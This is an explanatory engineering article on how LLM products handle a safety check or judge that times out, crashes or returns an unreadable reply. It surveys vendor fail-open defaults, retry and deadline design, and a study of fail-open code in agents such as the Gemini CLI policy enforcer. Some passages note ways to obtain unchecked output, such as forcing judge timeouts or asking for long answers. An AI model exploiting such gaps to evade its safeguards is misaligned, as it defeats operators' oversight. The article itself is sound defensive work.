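# When an AI safety check fails: abstaining, returning the draft, escalating or degrading, and the risk of shared provider outages

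## What a safety check does and how it can fail to answer

Many products built on a large language model (a program that writes text in reply to text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) run a safety check before showing the user the model's answer. The check, which product documents often call a guardrail, is an automatic test that the answer has to pass. Until the check clears them, the answer and any action the model proposes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are only drafts.

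Many safety checks depend on a model hosted by another company (a provider). Checks occasionally time out, crash or return nonsense, leaving the product with an unchecked draft. Engineers can decide in advance what the product does with that draft; otherwise they will only learn what it does during an outage. Many engineers plan to switch to a second provider when the first goes down, but that helps little if both are down at once.

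### One request, from question to answer

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its own guidance, is a convenient example because its makers have published much of its design. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the main stages, and the Service's *DSIT*, an official record of the tool from October 2025, adds the path that a single question takes.

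Suppose someone asks how to apply for a tax reference number. Before any model receives the question, the program runs a very simple input check, searching the question for text patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. In another input check, a language model returns pass or fail on whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, meaning an effort to talk the system out of its rules. A model also sorts the question by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a real question about guidance) and picks a way of responding. For a real question, the program searches roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 GOV.UK pages and sends the closest matches to the model along with the question. The model's reply is the draft.

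Next, the output check uses another model call to compare the draft with a list of rules against content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. A language model used as a safety check is called a judge, and a usable answer from it, either allow or block, is called a verdict. If the verdict is allow, the user sees the answer with links to the source pages.

In a product that can take actions as well as generate text, the output check sits between the proposed action and the tool that would carry it out. This position matters more than it does for text, which a user can read and disbelieve, because an action such as sending an email can't be undone.

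Other products put the judge elsewhere. LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the manual for a judge built into a widely used gateway (software that sits between an application and the models it calls), describes running the judge before the main model call, alongside it, or after it. The judge reads the user's request in the first two positions and a draft only in the last. If an input check fails, the request goes unscreened, but a later output check may still catch any resulting problem in the draft. There is usually no further check after an output check fails.

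### One judge call or several

GOV.UK Chat's output check dates from July 2024. Red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults, had exposed problems that the team did not believe better prompts would fix. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's design record, compares three ways to build the check. The team could make a separate judge call for each rule, which is transparent and flexible but slower and more expensive, and uses more of the calls the provider allows. It could put all the rules into one prompt and make a single call, but this would be less transparent, and there was some risk that such a complex prompt would fail. Or it could train a dedicated model on synthetic examples, which could be accurate but needed a large training set.

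The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because tests had shown good accuracy at lower cost and with less delay, and they had a pilot date to meet. That model is no longer used, since GOV.UK Chat now reaches its models through Amazon's Bedrock service, as *Support GOV.UK Chat* notes. The format remains in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a developer page from April 2026, where one reply from the judge still covers several numbered rules.

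The number of calls also affects how often the check fails to answer, an effect not listed among the pros and cons in the record. Suppose, for illustration, that each judge call fails once in 200 times, independently of the others. A single call then leaves 0.5% of drafts unjudged. With four separate calls, about 2% of drafts (1 − 0.995⁴) are missing at least one answer. The real figure would probably be lower, because calls to the same host tend to fail together. But when the single call fails, it leaves every rule unchecked, while four calls might still return three answers.

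GOV.UK Chat's design documents do not settle what happens to a draft when the judge call fails. *Output guardrails* contains no rule for it. A month earlier, in *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024), the team had decided to show "a crafted error message" when the call allowance ran out, but that decision concerned the calls that search for and write an answer, and it predates the output check. The closest statement is in the October 2025 record, where the Government Digital Service says results go to the user only "once passed by the guardrails". Read literally, this means an unjudged draft would not reach the user, but it describes the normal path and is weak evidence about what happens after an error. The team decided in *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) to publish the program's logic while keeping its prompts private, so the actual rule would have to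 be checked in the code.

### What counts as no verdict

A safety check gives a verdict if it runs on the current draft, finishes, replies within the time limit (how long the product waits before giving up), and sends a reply the program can read as allow or block. Any other outcome counts as no verdict.

When a safety check returns no verdict, the product can often detect that something went wrong, but it has almost no information about the draft. A block does provide some information, because it is a verdict. If a judge wrongly clears a harmful draft, nothing in the running program marks the mistake, so someone has to compare the verdict with human judgement later. The GOV.UK team considered wrong verdicts in 2024. It worried that false alarms would annoy users, and it accepted some missed bad answers because the pilot was closed. Its account does not cover a judge that returns no verdict.

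When a check returns no verdict, a product can fail open, which means letting the draft through, or fail closed, which means stopping it. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the manual for a commercial gateway named AISIX, describes a setting called fail_open, with one value that releases unchecked traffic and another that blocks it.

The simplest way to get no verdict is a timeout. If a product waits three seconds for its judge and the judge returns "block" after four, the product has already moved on, and the outcome counts as no verdict even though the judge was right. Network errors and quota errors appear sooner and are easier to notice. A network error occurs when, for example, the connection to the judge's host drops. A quota error occurs when the host is working but rejects the call because the product has used up its calls for that minute.

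Sometimes the check crashes. Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation of a guardrail library, lists a bad configuration, a missing software dependency and an invalid model name among the causes. A typo in the judge model's name in a settings file can disable every check in the product while the main model keeps answering normally.

A reply can also arrive on time but contain no readable verdict. GOV.UK Chat's judge is supposed to return `False | None` when a draft is fine and `True | "3, 4"` when it breaks rules 3 and 4. If it wrote "False, this looks fine to me", a strict parser (the code that turns the reply into a value) might not understand it, even though a person would. How often this happens therefore depends partly on the parser. LiteLLM accepts verdicts wrapped in formatting marks and treats a reply as a failure only if it still cannot parse it.

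A judge can also fail to answer by refusing. Judges are language models, and developers train language models to decline certain material. A judge asked whether a draft about poisons breaks a policy may reply that it cannot help with that. This reply should not be treated as a block, because it leaves open whether the draft breaks the policy, and the draft might just as well be a harmless summary of a murder trial.

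Finally, the check may never have run. API7 documents that no check runs on the gateway's Files routes, which applications use to upload and download files, whatever checks the operator has attached and whatever the value of fail_open. A keyword filter that would refuse a sentence in a chat message never receives the same sentence in an uploaded file. The usage log's fields for guardrail evidence stay empty, so an operator who turns on a fail-closed check gets no warning that it doesn't cover these routes.

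Coverage can also lapse less obviously, as when an operator attaches a check to one model and then places that model in a group. Requests addressed to the group skip the check, even when the gateway passes them to that model. The setting for failing open or closed has no effect in such cases, because it is used only when a check applies and cannot finish.

### Code with room for only two answers

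A safety check can end in a pass, a fail or no verdict, but programmers often write it as a function that returns only pass or fail. When the check reaches no verdict, the function must still return one of those two values, whether or not anyone has considered which it should be.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how programs handle model replies, gives an example from STORM, an open-source research agent. STORM first asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. It instructs the model to reply "Yes." if it is, or "No." with a numbered reason if it isn't. The code then checks only whether the reply starts with "No", rejecting the topic if it does and approving it otherwise.

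| What comes back | What it means | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes." | acceptable | approves |
| "No. The input violates reason 2" | unacceptable | rejects |
| "no" | unacceptable | approves |
| "I can't help with that." | no verdict | approves |
| an empty string | no verdict | approves |
| "None of the reasons applies." | acceptable | rejects |
| an error that interrupts the program | no verdict | rejects |

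Weng and colleagues point out the cases of the lower-case "no" and the refusal. The results for the empty string and the sentence beginning with "None" follow from the same line of code. The last row comes from a separate branch of the function, which, when it catches an error, reports the input as inappropriate.

So the same short function fails closed when the program hits an error and fails open when the model returns something unexpected. This looks like an accident of how the test was written, since it is hard to see why anyone would want that combination. Code that approves whenever it finds no sign of trouble will also approve an empty or garbled reply. If STORM had looked for "Yes." and rejected everything else, it would have rejected every unreadable reply. The programmer may have thought the two tests were interchangeable, which they are as long as the model follows its instructions.

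Some products document what they do when a check fails. LiteLLM's judge scores a draft from 0 to 100, and the gateway can block the draft only if it parses the score and finds it below the threshold. If the judge call fails, the gateway logs a warning and returns the draft. The on_failure setting can be confusing because it applies to drafts that fail the judge's test, not to failures of the judge itself. An operator who sets it to "block" might reasonably expect protection in both cases, but the gateway still returns the draft when the judge call fails.

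Mend's library records the third outcome, a broken check, in a separate field. When a check breaks, the default result has one flag showing that execution failed and another showing that no rule was enforced. An application that reads only the enforcement flag cannot tell a broken check from a clean pass. Mend calls this default "fail-safe", which many readers would take to mean that the request is blocked, but the request can continue.

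Giving a check more possible results does not necessarily provide one for when it fails to finish. A design record for an extension to TYPO3, a content management system, proposes "a richer answer than a boolean" (a two-valued variable) and lists five verdicts: allow, redact, retry, require approval and deny. Drupal, another such system, has result types for passing, stopping and rewriting text. All of these results are for a check that finished, so a crash needs separate handling.

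The confusion can carry over into monitoring. When API7's gateway fails closed, it records the event in its latency metrics as "blocked", the same result as for a real policy violation, and puts the cause in a separate label. An operator who charts only the blocks will see an outage as a surge in policy violations. An upgrade can also change what happens when a check fails. API7 changed the default for fail_open from true to false in version 0.11.0, so products that had never set it began blocking unchecked requests instead of releasing them after the upgrade.

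The repair in code is small. The program returns allow only for a reply that matches the agreed form of allow, returns block only for a reply that matches the agreed form of block, and returns no verdict for everything else, including errors and timeouts. It also records which of the three it was. (A check that never ran needs a different remedy, because the function that would report it is never called.)

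When the check fails to answer, the product can handle the draft in four ways. It can return the draft, showing it or acting on it as if the check had cleared it. It can abstain, withholding the draft and telling the user that it cannot answer now. It can escalate, holding the draft while a person or a second check decides. Or it can serve a degraded response, a deliberately limited one whose safety does not depend on the failed check, such as a fixed list of links to official pages. Returning the draft is called failing open. The other three options are ways to fail closed because they keep an unchecked draft from going out, so an operator who sets a product to fail closed must still decide what the user will see.

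## Time limits and retries

When a safety check replies after the time limit, the product treats the draft as having no verdict and applies its failure policy, the rule for such drafts. The choice of time limit therefore largely determines how many drafts a day need one of these four responses.

### Choosing the limit

Engineers describe a check's speed in percentiles. If its 99th-percentile latency is 800 milliseconds, 1% of calls take longer than that. A product that checks a million drafts a day with an 800-millisecond time limit will get no verdict on 10,000 of them, even when nothing is broken.

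Amazon's engineers first pick a tolerable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and then set the time limit at the matching latency percentile, here the 99.9th (*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, Amazon Builders' Library). For the product above, a 0.1% rate means 1,000 false timeouts a day. In an ordinary service, a false timeout usually leads to one more attempt. With a safety check, the user may get an apology or an unchecked answer, so it is hard to choose a tolerable rate before setting the failure policy.

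The method works poorly for calls that cross the internet, where network delay varies, and many products reach their judge that way. It also works poorly when slow calls take barely longer than typical ones. Suppose half of all calls finish within 300 milliseconds and 99.9% within 320, and the limit is set at 320. If every call then slows by 30 milliseconds, more than half of them miss the limit. The article advises adding some padding in such cases. It also describes a system with a limit of about 20 milliseconds that timed out just after each new release, because the timer included the time needed to set up a secure connection. A judge with the same fault would leave drafts unchecked just after a release, when the product's newest code is least tested.

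Late verdicts are probably more common on long drafts, since the judge has more text to read. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its book on running large services, warns that short deadlines can cause requests that need more processing to fail consistently. A product that fails open would then skip its check mostly on long answers, which also have the most room for a violation. A user might be able to get an unchecked answer just by asking for a long one.

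A very long time limit causes a different problem, because each waiting request occupies part of the server. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second and normally finishes each in 100 milliseconds, so only about 100 threads are busy. If 5% of requests start to hang and the limit is 100 seconds, those 50 requests a second would need 5,000 threads, and the error rate climbs to 80.4%. With a one-second limit, the hung requests would occupy about 50 threads, and the other 95% would finish as usual. Similarly, a judge that hangs on a few drafts can take down the whole product, even for users whose drafts it could have checked.

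Published figures are only a rough starting point for setting a time limit. In *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a July 2026 blog post, Pan puts a lightweight jailbreak detector at 15 to 40 milliseconds and a dedicated moderation classifier at under 90. Pan does not explain how they were measured and gives no comparable figure for a judge built on a full language model, which has its own queues and slow starts. A team has to measure its own judge on its own drafts at its busiest hour.

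### One deadline for the whole request

The user waits for the whole request, so the model, the check and any retry have to share one time limit. Google sets a single deadline when the request arrives and passes the remaining time on to each server. If the first server has 30 seconds and uses 7, the second gets 23. If the second uses 4, the third gets 19.

Here is how that could work in a chatbot that promises some response within 8 seconds. The figures are invented.

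| Step | Time taken | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Search for source passages | 0.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Model writes the draft | 4.5 s | 3.0 s |
| First judge call, limit 1.5 s, no reply | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Short random wait | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Second judge call, limit 1.1 s, no reply | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Product applies its failure policy | 0.2 s | 0 s |

The last row needs its own share of the time, or the user's connection may close before the product can send even an apology.

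Now suppose the model takes 7 seconds to write the draft. That leaves half a second, of which 0.2 seconds are reserved for the fallback. Google advises servers to check the time left before starting each stage. The judge usually needs 0.8 seconds and cannot finish in the remaining 0.3, so the product should skip the call and apply its failure policy immediately. The draft then has no verdict, even though the judge was working normally, because the model took too long to write it.

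Pan proposes subtracting the check's time from the total before setting the model's time limit. If a product promises its first words in 2 seconds and the output check takes 400 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, the model gets 1.6 seconds. The product will then cut off more slow model calls, but this is usually safer than running out of time for the check, since a product with no draft has nothing unsafe to release.

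Setting a separate fixed time limit for each stage also causes problems. In another of Google's examples, a server with 2 seconds left calls a third server and allows it 20 seconds. The third server starts work after 5 seconds, when the original caller has already given up. A judge call that keeps running after its request has ended costs money and delays drafts that users are still waiting for, so the product should cancel it if the judge's host allows that.

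### Several checks at once

Many products run more than one check on a draft, such as one for personal data and another for dangerous advice. Three checks that each take 400 milliseconds take 1.2 seconds in series but 400 milliseconds in parallel. Pan recommends running checks in parallel when they don't depend on each other.

Running checks in parallel saves time but does not make verdicts more complete. As with one judge call per rule, each added check may fail to return an answer. If three checks each have a time limit set at the 99th percentile of their response times, and their delays are independent, about 3% of drafts will be missing at least one result. Some of the time saved is better used to extend the limits.

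When checks run in series, the product can skip the remaining calls if the first check blocks the draft, and a check that finishes early leaves more time for the next. Whether checks run in series or in parallel, one block decides the verdict, even if another check returns no answer. If two checks allow the draft and the third returns no answer, there is still no verdict.

### What a retry can recover

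The obvious response to a timeout is to retry the call. How much this helps depends on why the first call was slow, as the figures for a million drafts a day show.

| Limit set at | No verdict, without a retry | After one retry, if slow calls are independent | After one retry, if half stay slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 50,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 99th percentile | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
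| 99.9th percentile | 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

In the middle row, 10,000 drafts miss the time limit. If slowness is random, 1% of the retries are also slow, so 100 drafts still miss it. If half of the retries are slow, 5,000 still miss it. The pessimistic column is often closer to the truth, because a long draft is still long on the second attempt and an overloaded host rarely recovers within a second. A team can find its own figure by logging how often a retry succeeds after a timeout.

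The cause of a delay also determines how to divide the time. With 2 seconds available, a product could make one call with a 2-second limit or two calls with 1 second each. Two short calls work better for random delays, such as those caused by a dropped packet, but worse for long drafts, because a draft that takes the judge 1.5 seconds to read will time out both times.

Google also describes the hedged request, in which a client that has waited a while sends a second copy to another machine without cancelling the first. The client takes whichever reply arrives first and cancels the other call. This avoids discarding a verdict that was almost ready, but adds some load.

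Google advises against retrying malformed requests and permanent errors, which would include a misspelled judge name. An unreadable reply is a better candidate for a retry, since a language model may word its answer differently the second time. A product should never rerun a check that blocked a draft in the hope that it will allow the draft. If a judge wrongly clears a harmful draft one time in ten, three independent attempts give the draft a 27% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9³).

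The system should also retry only the judge call. According to the Amazon Builders' Library article, repeating a call with side effects is unsafe unless the receiving service guarantees that the effect happens only once. The judge only reads the draft, so calling it twice does no harm. Rerunning the whole request could send an email twice, and it would produce a new draft that also needs a verdict.

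### Random delays and retry limits

If 500 judge calls fail together and each client waits exactly one second, the host receives all 500 again in one burst. Engineers avoid this by adding a random amount, called jitter, to each delay. They often combine it with exponential backoff, in which the delay grows with every failed attempt (say 1, 2, then 4 seconds). A chatbot with 3 seconds to spare can't wait through long backoff delays, but a random wait of up to 400 milliseconds still spreads out the burst. Background jobs can wait much longer.

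Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. The Amazon article describes five layers that each try three times, so one request at the top can produce 243 calls at the bottom (3⁵). Google's example has three layers with four attempts each, which makes 64 calls. In an AI product, if the application, the gateway and the provider's client library each try three times, one draft can lead to 27 judge calls. Amazon and Google both recommend retrying in only one layer.

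A cap on total retries helps too. Google suggests a retry budget, for example 60 retries a minute for each running copy of the program, after which failed calls are not retried. Amazon uses a token bucket, a counter that drops with each retry and refills at a fixed rate. When failures are rare, the bucket stays full and every failed call can be retried, but an outage empties it and limits retries to the refill rate.

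### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a piece of code that stops calling a component that keeps failing. It has three states:

- Closed: calls go through as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after too many failures, say half of the last 100 calls, the breaker makes no calls and returns at once.
- Half-open: after a pause, say 30 seconds, it lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed it closes again, and if they fail it reopens.

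The names come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit, so an open breaker lets nothing through. "Open" means almost the opposite in "fail open", so a product can have an open breaker and still fail closed.

While the breaker is open, it still has to return something to the calling code. Programmers often supply a harmless default, such as an empty list for a panel of shopping recommendations. In a safety check, however, an empty list of violations means the draft is clean, so this default would approve every draft while the judge was down. Returning "block" would make the outage look like policy violations, as in API7's metrics. The breaker should return no verdict, with the reason "breaker open", and the failure policy should then take over.

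While the breaker is open, users get the fallback immediately instead of waiting for a call that will probably fail, and the judge's host has less load. But the breaker also blocks calls that would have returned a verdict. At a million drafts a day, or about 700 a minute, a breaker that stays open for ten minutes leaves nearly 7,000 drafts unjudged. If half of the judge calls would still have succeeded, about 3,500 of those drafts missed a verdict. In a product that fails open, tripping the breaker switches off the check for everyone, and an attacker who can make the judge time out could trip it deliberately.

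The Amazon article gives more general reasons for caution about breakers. They give a system a second mode of operation that is hard to test, and they can add a good deal of time to recovery. The article favors limiting retries with a token bucket, which doesn't restrict first attempts. That seems the better starting point for a safety check, because the system still tries to check every draft once. A breaker becomes more attractive when the judge is completely down and waiting for it is delaying the rest of the product.

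### How retries keep a judge down

Retries can also turn a short fault into a long one. Suppose a judge's host can finish 100 calls a second and normally receives 80. A network fault slows it for half a minute, and calls start to queue for longer than the product's time limit. The product abandons them and retries, making up to three attempts per draft, which raises demand to 240 calls a second. If the host doesn't detect abandoned calls, it keeps processing them while newer calls time out in the queue.

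After the network fault clears, the host still receives 240 calls a second against a capacity of 100, and nearly every call still times out. With three attempts per draft, traffic would have to fall below about 33 drafts a second before the queue could shrink, although the host easily handled 80 before the fault. If a budget had limited retries to 10% of traffic, demand would have peaked at 88 calls a second and the queue would have drained by itself.

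Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named this pattern a metastable failure. A trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. Engineers who look only for the trigger may find that it ended long ago and that fixing it doesn't end the failure. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, agrees that the loop is important but thinks the paper overstates how new the problem is, since specialists in control systems, operations research and health care have long known similar ones.

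Huang and colleagues (2022) searched more than 600 public incident reports for such cases and found 21. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and engineers' errors accounted for about 45% of the triggers. The 21 cases are a poor guide to how common the problem is, because companies choose which incidents to publish and a report may leave out the loop. The cases also come from cloud computing in general, and a judge may behave somewhat differently, but the mechanism requires only a service with limited capacity and clients that retry.

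In an outage of that length, the product that normally gets no verdict on 10,000 drafts a day would get none on about 167,000 in four hours, or 417,000 in ten. A fallback that seemed acceptable for 1% of users would then apply to all of them for most of a working day. Users can also worsen the loop by asking again after an error, which creates a new draft and another judge call.

Recovery requires breaking the loop by switching off retries or rejecting requests until the queue clears. Google recommends that an overloaded server reject calls early, using few resources, and avoid working on calls whose deadline has passed. Serving the newest calls first can also help, because their callers are more likely to still be waiting. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* recommends that clients limit the number of retries or the elapsed time to avoid such backlogs.

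Predicting whether a system is vulnerable is harder. Huang and colleagues describe choosing how close to its limits to run a system as a best guess. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services to find the dangerous conditions in advance. A product team can run a simpler test by slowing its judge, restoring its normal speed, and checking whether verdicts return without intervention.

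### Streaming

In the setups described so far, the user sees nothing until the verdict arrives. Many chat products instead stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, which makes the wait feel shorter. Waiting to check the complete draft would remove that benefit, so the product has to check the text in pieces or show it to the user before it has been checked.

According to Microsoft's *Content streaming* (April 2026 version), the Azure cloud service offers two ways to filter streamed text from the OpenAI models it hosts. The default mode buffers text, filters it, and releases it in chunks once they pass. The asynchronous mode shows text immediately and runs the filter in the background. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees that the filter's signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

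A thousand characters is roughly 170 English words, longer than many chatbot answers. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the filter's result covers about 990 characters, all of which the user could already have seen. In its sample of a harmless answer, the marker for the end of the text arrives before the last filter result, so an application that stopped reading at that marker would miss that result.

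Microsoft promised the same window in *Content filtering* in October 2024, but the asynchronous mode was then a preview for customers it had approved to modify their filters. The mode is now generally available to all customers. Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for internal developer tools and creative writing assistants.

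Some programmers will change the setting without thinking about safety. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular developer library, addresses programmers whose text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It says users have reported fixing this by switching the filter from default to asynchronous. The chunks were a sign that the filter was checking text before release, so a programmer who makes the switch to fix the display also loses that check before release.

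Microsoft tells customers who use the asynchronous mode to redact text that the filter flags late. Pan calls this "theater" because the user has already read the words. That is about right for a single dangerous sentence, but too harsh for a long answer, where stopping the stream still prevents the rest from appearing.

Pan prefers checking in chunks, with some earlier text carried into each check so that it can catch a violation split across two chunks. Smaller chunks reach the user sooner but require more checks, and each check can time out. If a product splits an answer into ten chunks and sets the time limit for each check at the 99th percentile of check times, nearly 10% of answers will have at least one late check (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming independent delays. The failure policy then has to handle an answer that the user has already partly read. Proposed actions are simpler. A product gains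 nothing by streaming part of an email to the program that sends it, so it can hold the whole action until the check finishes.

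## Returning the unchecked draft

A user who receives an unchecked draft sees an ordinary answer and no sign of a problem. Many products return unchecked drafts without anyone on the team having decided that they should, because the software they are built on does this by default.

### Defaults in widely used products

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* covers the case where Azure's filter for OpenAI models is down. Google sells a similar filter, Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes its use with the Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* describes its use in a service for building search assistants. OpenAI's *Quickstart* introduces the company's free guardrail library for programmers. TrueFoundry sells a gateway whose checks have three settings. Microsoft's preview documentation explains that Copilot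 Studio, the company's tool for building agents, can send each action to an outside security service for approval before the agent takes it.

| Product and setting | When the check cannot answer | What the customer can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Returns the draft with status 200 | An error object reads "The contents are not filtered" |
| Model Armor with Gemini | Skips the check and continues | Permission and quota problems still cause errors |
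| Model Armor with Discovery Engine | Rejects the request | The customer can choose to fail open |
| TrueFoundry, "Enforce" | Blocks | The customer picks the setting |
| TrueFoundry, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" | Lets the draft through | Violations still lead to a block |
| TrueFoundry, "Audit" | Lets the draft through | Violations also go through, with a log entry |
| OpenAI guardrail library | Continues and reports no violation | A strict mode raises an error instead |
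| Copilot Studio, outside security service | Runs the action after one second | An administrator can choose to block |

On Azure, a program can easily miss the warning. The response has status 200, the web's ordinary code for success. In Microsoft's example of an unfiltered answer, the field giving the reason the model stopped writing also has the same value as in ordinary answers. Only the error object distinguishes the two, and the program has to look for it. Microsoft lists this check as a best practice, so an application fails open unless its programmers add the check and decide what to do when it finds the error.

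Microsoft's documentation described the same behavior in October 2024, but the error was then in a field called `content_filter_result`. In the April 2026 version, the field is called `content_filter_results`. If the service changed along with the documentation, a program that still checks for the old name would treat every unfiltered answer as a filtered one.

Two Google services have opposite defaults for when the Model Armor filter fails. With Gemini, the platform skips Model Armor if it is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, and Google Cloud warns that this can expose unscreened prompts or responses. Discovery Engine rejects the request unless the customer chooses otherwise. Even with Gemini, though, a request fails if it names a missing Model Armor template.

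OpenAI calls its library's default "Fail-Safe", the same confusing name that Mend uses. If a check breaks, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`, which is also the value for a draft that passed. OpenAI's *TypeScript Quickstart* describes the same default for the TypeScript version. Strict mode raises an error when a check breaks, but the sample code in the Python guide handles only the error for a policy violation. A programmer who copied the sample and turned on strict mode would need to add a second handler, or a broken check could crash the application.

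TrueFoundry calls "Enforce But Ignore On Error" "the safest default" because an outage of the check won't take down the customer's application. The same page opens with dangers that guardrails are supposed to prevent, including a coding agent that deletes files and a healthcare assistant that invents a dosage, and both could happen under this setting while the check is down. TrueFoundry also skips output checks on streamed answers, so a customer who chooses the stricter "Enforce" setting and turns on streaming still sends out unchecked drafts.

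By default, if the security service hasn't replied within one second, a Copilot Studio agent "assumes approval and continues" with the action, according to Microsoft. Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* described the same rule in September 2025. According to the preview documentation, an administrator can choose to block the action when the service is late or returns an error. But a note on the same page repeats that the action goes ahead after one second, without mentioning this option, so an administrator who selects it should test it with a deliberately slow reply.

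### How open-source agents handle invalid replies

Product manuals contain little information about the code programmers write themselves. Weng and colleagues, whose study includes the STORM example, examined 40 popular open-source agents with 13.4 million lines of code in four programming languages. They found 496 call sites, which are places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

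Missing checks are hard to find by reading code, because there is nothing to read. For each call site, the researchers therefore made a list of the conditions that the program ought to enforce and a separate list of the conditions that it does enforce. Four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, did the initial work:

- One read the code around the call and described the call's purpose, leaving out how the code achieved it.
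- Another saw only this description and listed the expected conditions, for example that the program runs only tools it had offered to the model. It could include a condition only if it could give an example of a failure that would occur without it.
- Another saw only the code and listed the conditions that the code enforced.
- The last compared the two lists and rated each expected condition as satisfied, partial, misplaced, missing or conflicting. "Conflicting" means that the code permits what the condition forbids.

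Separating the second and third agents matters because someone who has read the code tends to accept its omissions as normal.

Three of the researchers then checked the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments. They agreed closely on the ratings, scoring 0.96 on two measures for which 1 is perfect agreement. On the expected conditions, they scored 0.95 on one measure and 0.60 on the other, Cohen's kappa. The researchers point out that kappa can be low when nearly all the judgments are the same, as they were here. Even so, the expected conditions are partly a matter of opinion, and another team might have listed somewhat different ones.

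Of the 2,699 expected conditions, 1,697 (63%) were not fully satisfied. The researchers attribute 146 of these gaps to fail-open handling, in which the program replaces an invalid reply with a default or passes a failure on as a normal result. The 146 gaps occurred at 128 call sites, about a quarter of all call sites, and in 30 of the 40 systems. They made up 9% of all gaps but 44% of the conflicting ratings (57 of 130).

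This category is broader than safety checks that fail open. One of its examples is JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant that makes no tool call if the model's reply doesn't contain "yes", which is not a dangerous default. Only 50 of the 496 call sites used a model's classification or score to decide what the program did next, and most safety judges would fall in that group. The study is good evidence that programmers often turn a failed model call into an ordinary value, but it doesn't measure how many safety checks fail open.

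### The policy enforcer in Gemini CLI

The clearest safety example in the study comes from Gemini CLI, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Users can turn on a policy enforcer, which asks a language model whether each proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model is supposed to reply "allow", "deny" or "ask the user".

The enforcer's code can return a result at six points, five of which allow the call. It allows the call if the model's reply is empty, if it can't parse the reply, or if the request to the model fails. If a tool has no policy, the enforcer checks the call against an empty policy. It can deny a call only when it can parse the model's reply.

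Two later guards in the program fail closed, blocking the call if a checker raises an error. But the enforcer catches its own errors and returns "allow", so the guards never receive one. Without the enforcer's error handling for failed requests, the guards would presumably have blocked the call. That handling made the program less safe, though it probably looked like a way to make it more reliable.

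Weng and colleagues recommend failing closed on every path, but their own tests suggest that this is rarely the most urgent repair. They looked for gaps that would let a bad reply, caused by an attacker or by the model's own mistake, reach code that acted on it without further checks. Of the 146 fail-open gaps, 23 fit this description. Enforcing the missing condition would have narrowed the harmful path for one of those 23 and completely broken it for none. By comparison, 26 gaps that fit the description involved programs running an action without validating it, and enforcing the missing condition would have broken or narrowed the path for 23 of them. Engineers with limited time should probably start with unvalidated actions.

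But the result is less informative about outages. The researchers were looking for bad replies from a model, and they didn't test what happens when a judge times out while another model's harmful draft is waiting. They also excluded gaps that appear only in a non-default configuration, which probably ruled out the Gemini CLI enforcer, since users have to turn it on.

### Recording a failure as approval

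The argument against failing open has four premises: the product records the failure as an approval, drafts with no verdict are more dangerous than average, later steps rely on the check having run, and some harms cannot be undone.

The OpenAI library and the Gemini CLI enforcer both illustrate the first premise, because each returns the same value for a failure as for a pass. Suppose a judge that normally blocks 1,000 drafts a day is down for six hours. A product that fails open records about 750 blocks that day, and a manager looking at the chart may conclude that the model is behaving better. Once the judge recovers, the team has no list of the drafts that went unchecked.

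The best objection is that this is a record-keeping problem. A product can return the draft and still record that it is unchecked, as Mend's library does with its separate failure field. The team can run the judge on those drafts later. With spare capacity for 10 judge calls a second, the team could check 10,000 drafts in about 17 minutes and then warn the users who received a bad answer.

The objection seems right to me for text, so this premise supports keeping better records more than it supports withholding drafts. A later check is much less useful for actions, since the team may only learn from it that the agent has already sent the wrong file.

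### Why drafts with no verdict may be more dangerous

The product in the earlier example gets no verdict on 10,000 of its million drafts a day. If 0.1% of all drafts, or 1,000 a day, are harmful and the failures are random, about 10 of those 10,000 drafts are harmful.

But failures may not be random. If the judge returns no verdict on 5% of harmful drafts, 50 of them pass unchecked, and the harmful share of the unchecked drafts rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The table holds the total number of drafts with no verdict at 10,000 and varies only the percentage of harmful drafts that get no verdict.

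| Harmful drafts that get no verdict | Harmful drafts returned unchecked | Harmful share of unchecked drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 200 | 2% |
| 50% | 500 | 5% |

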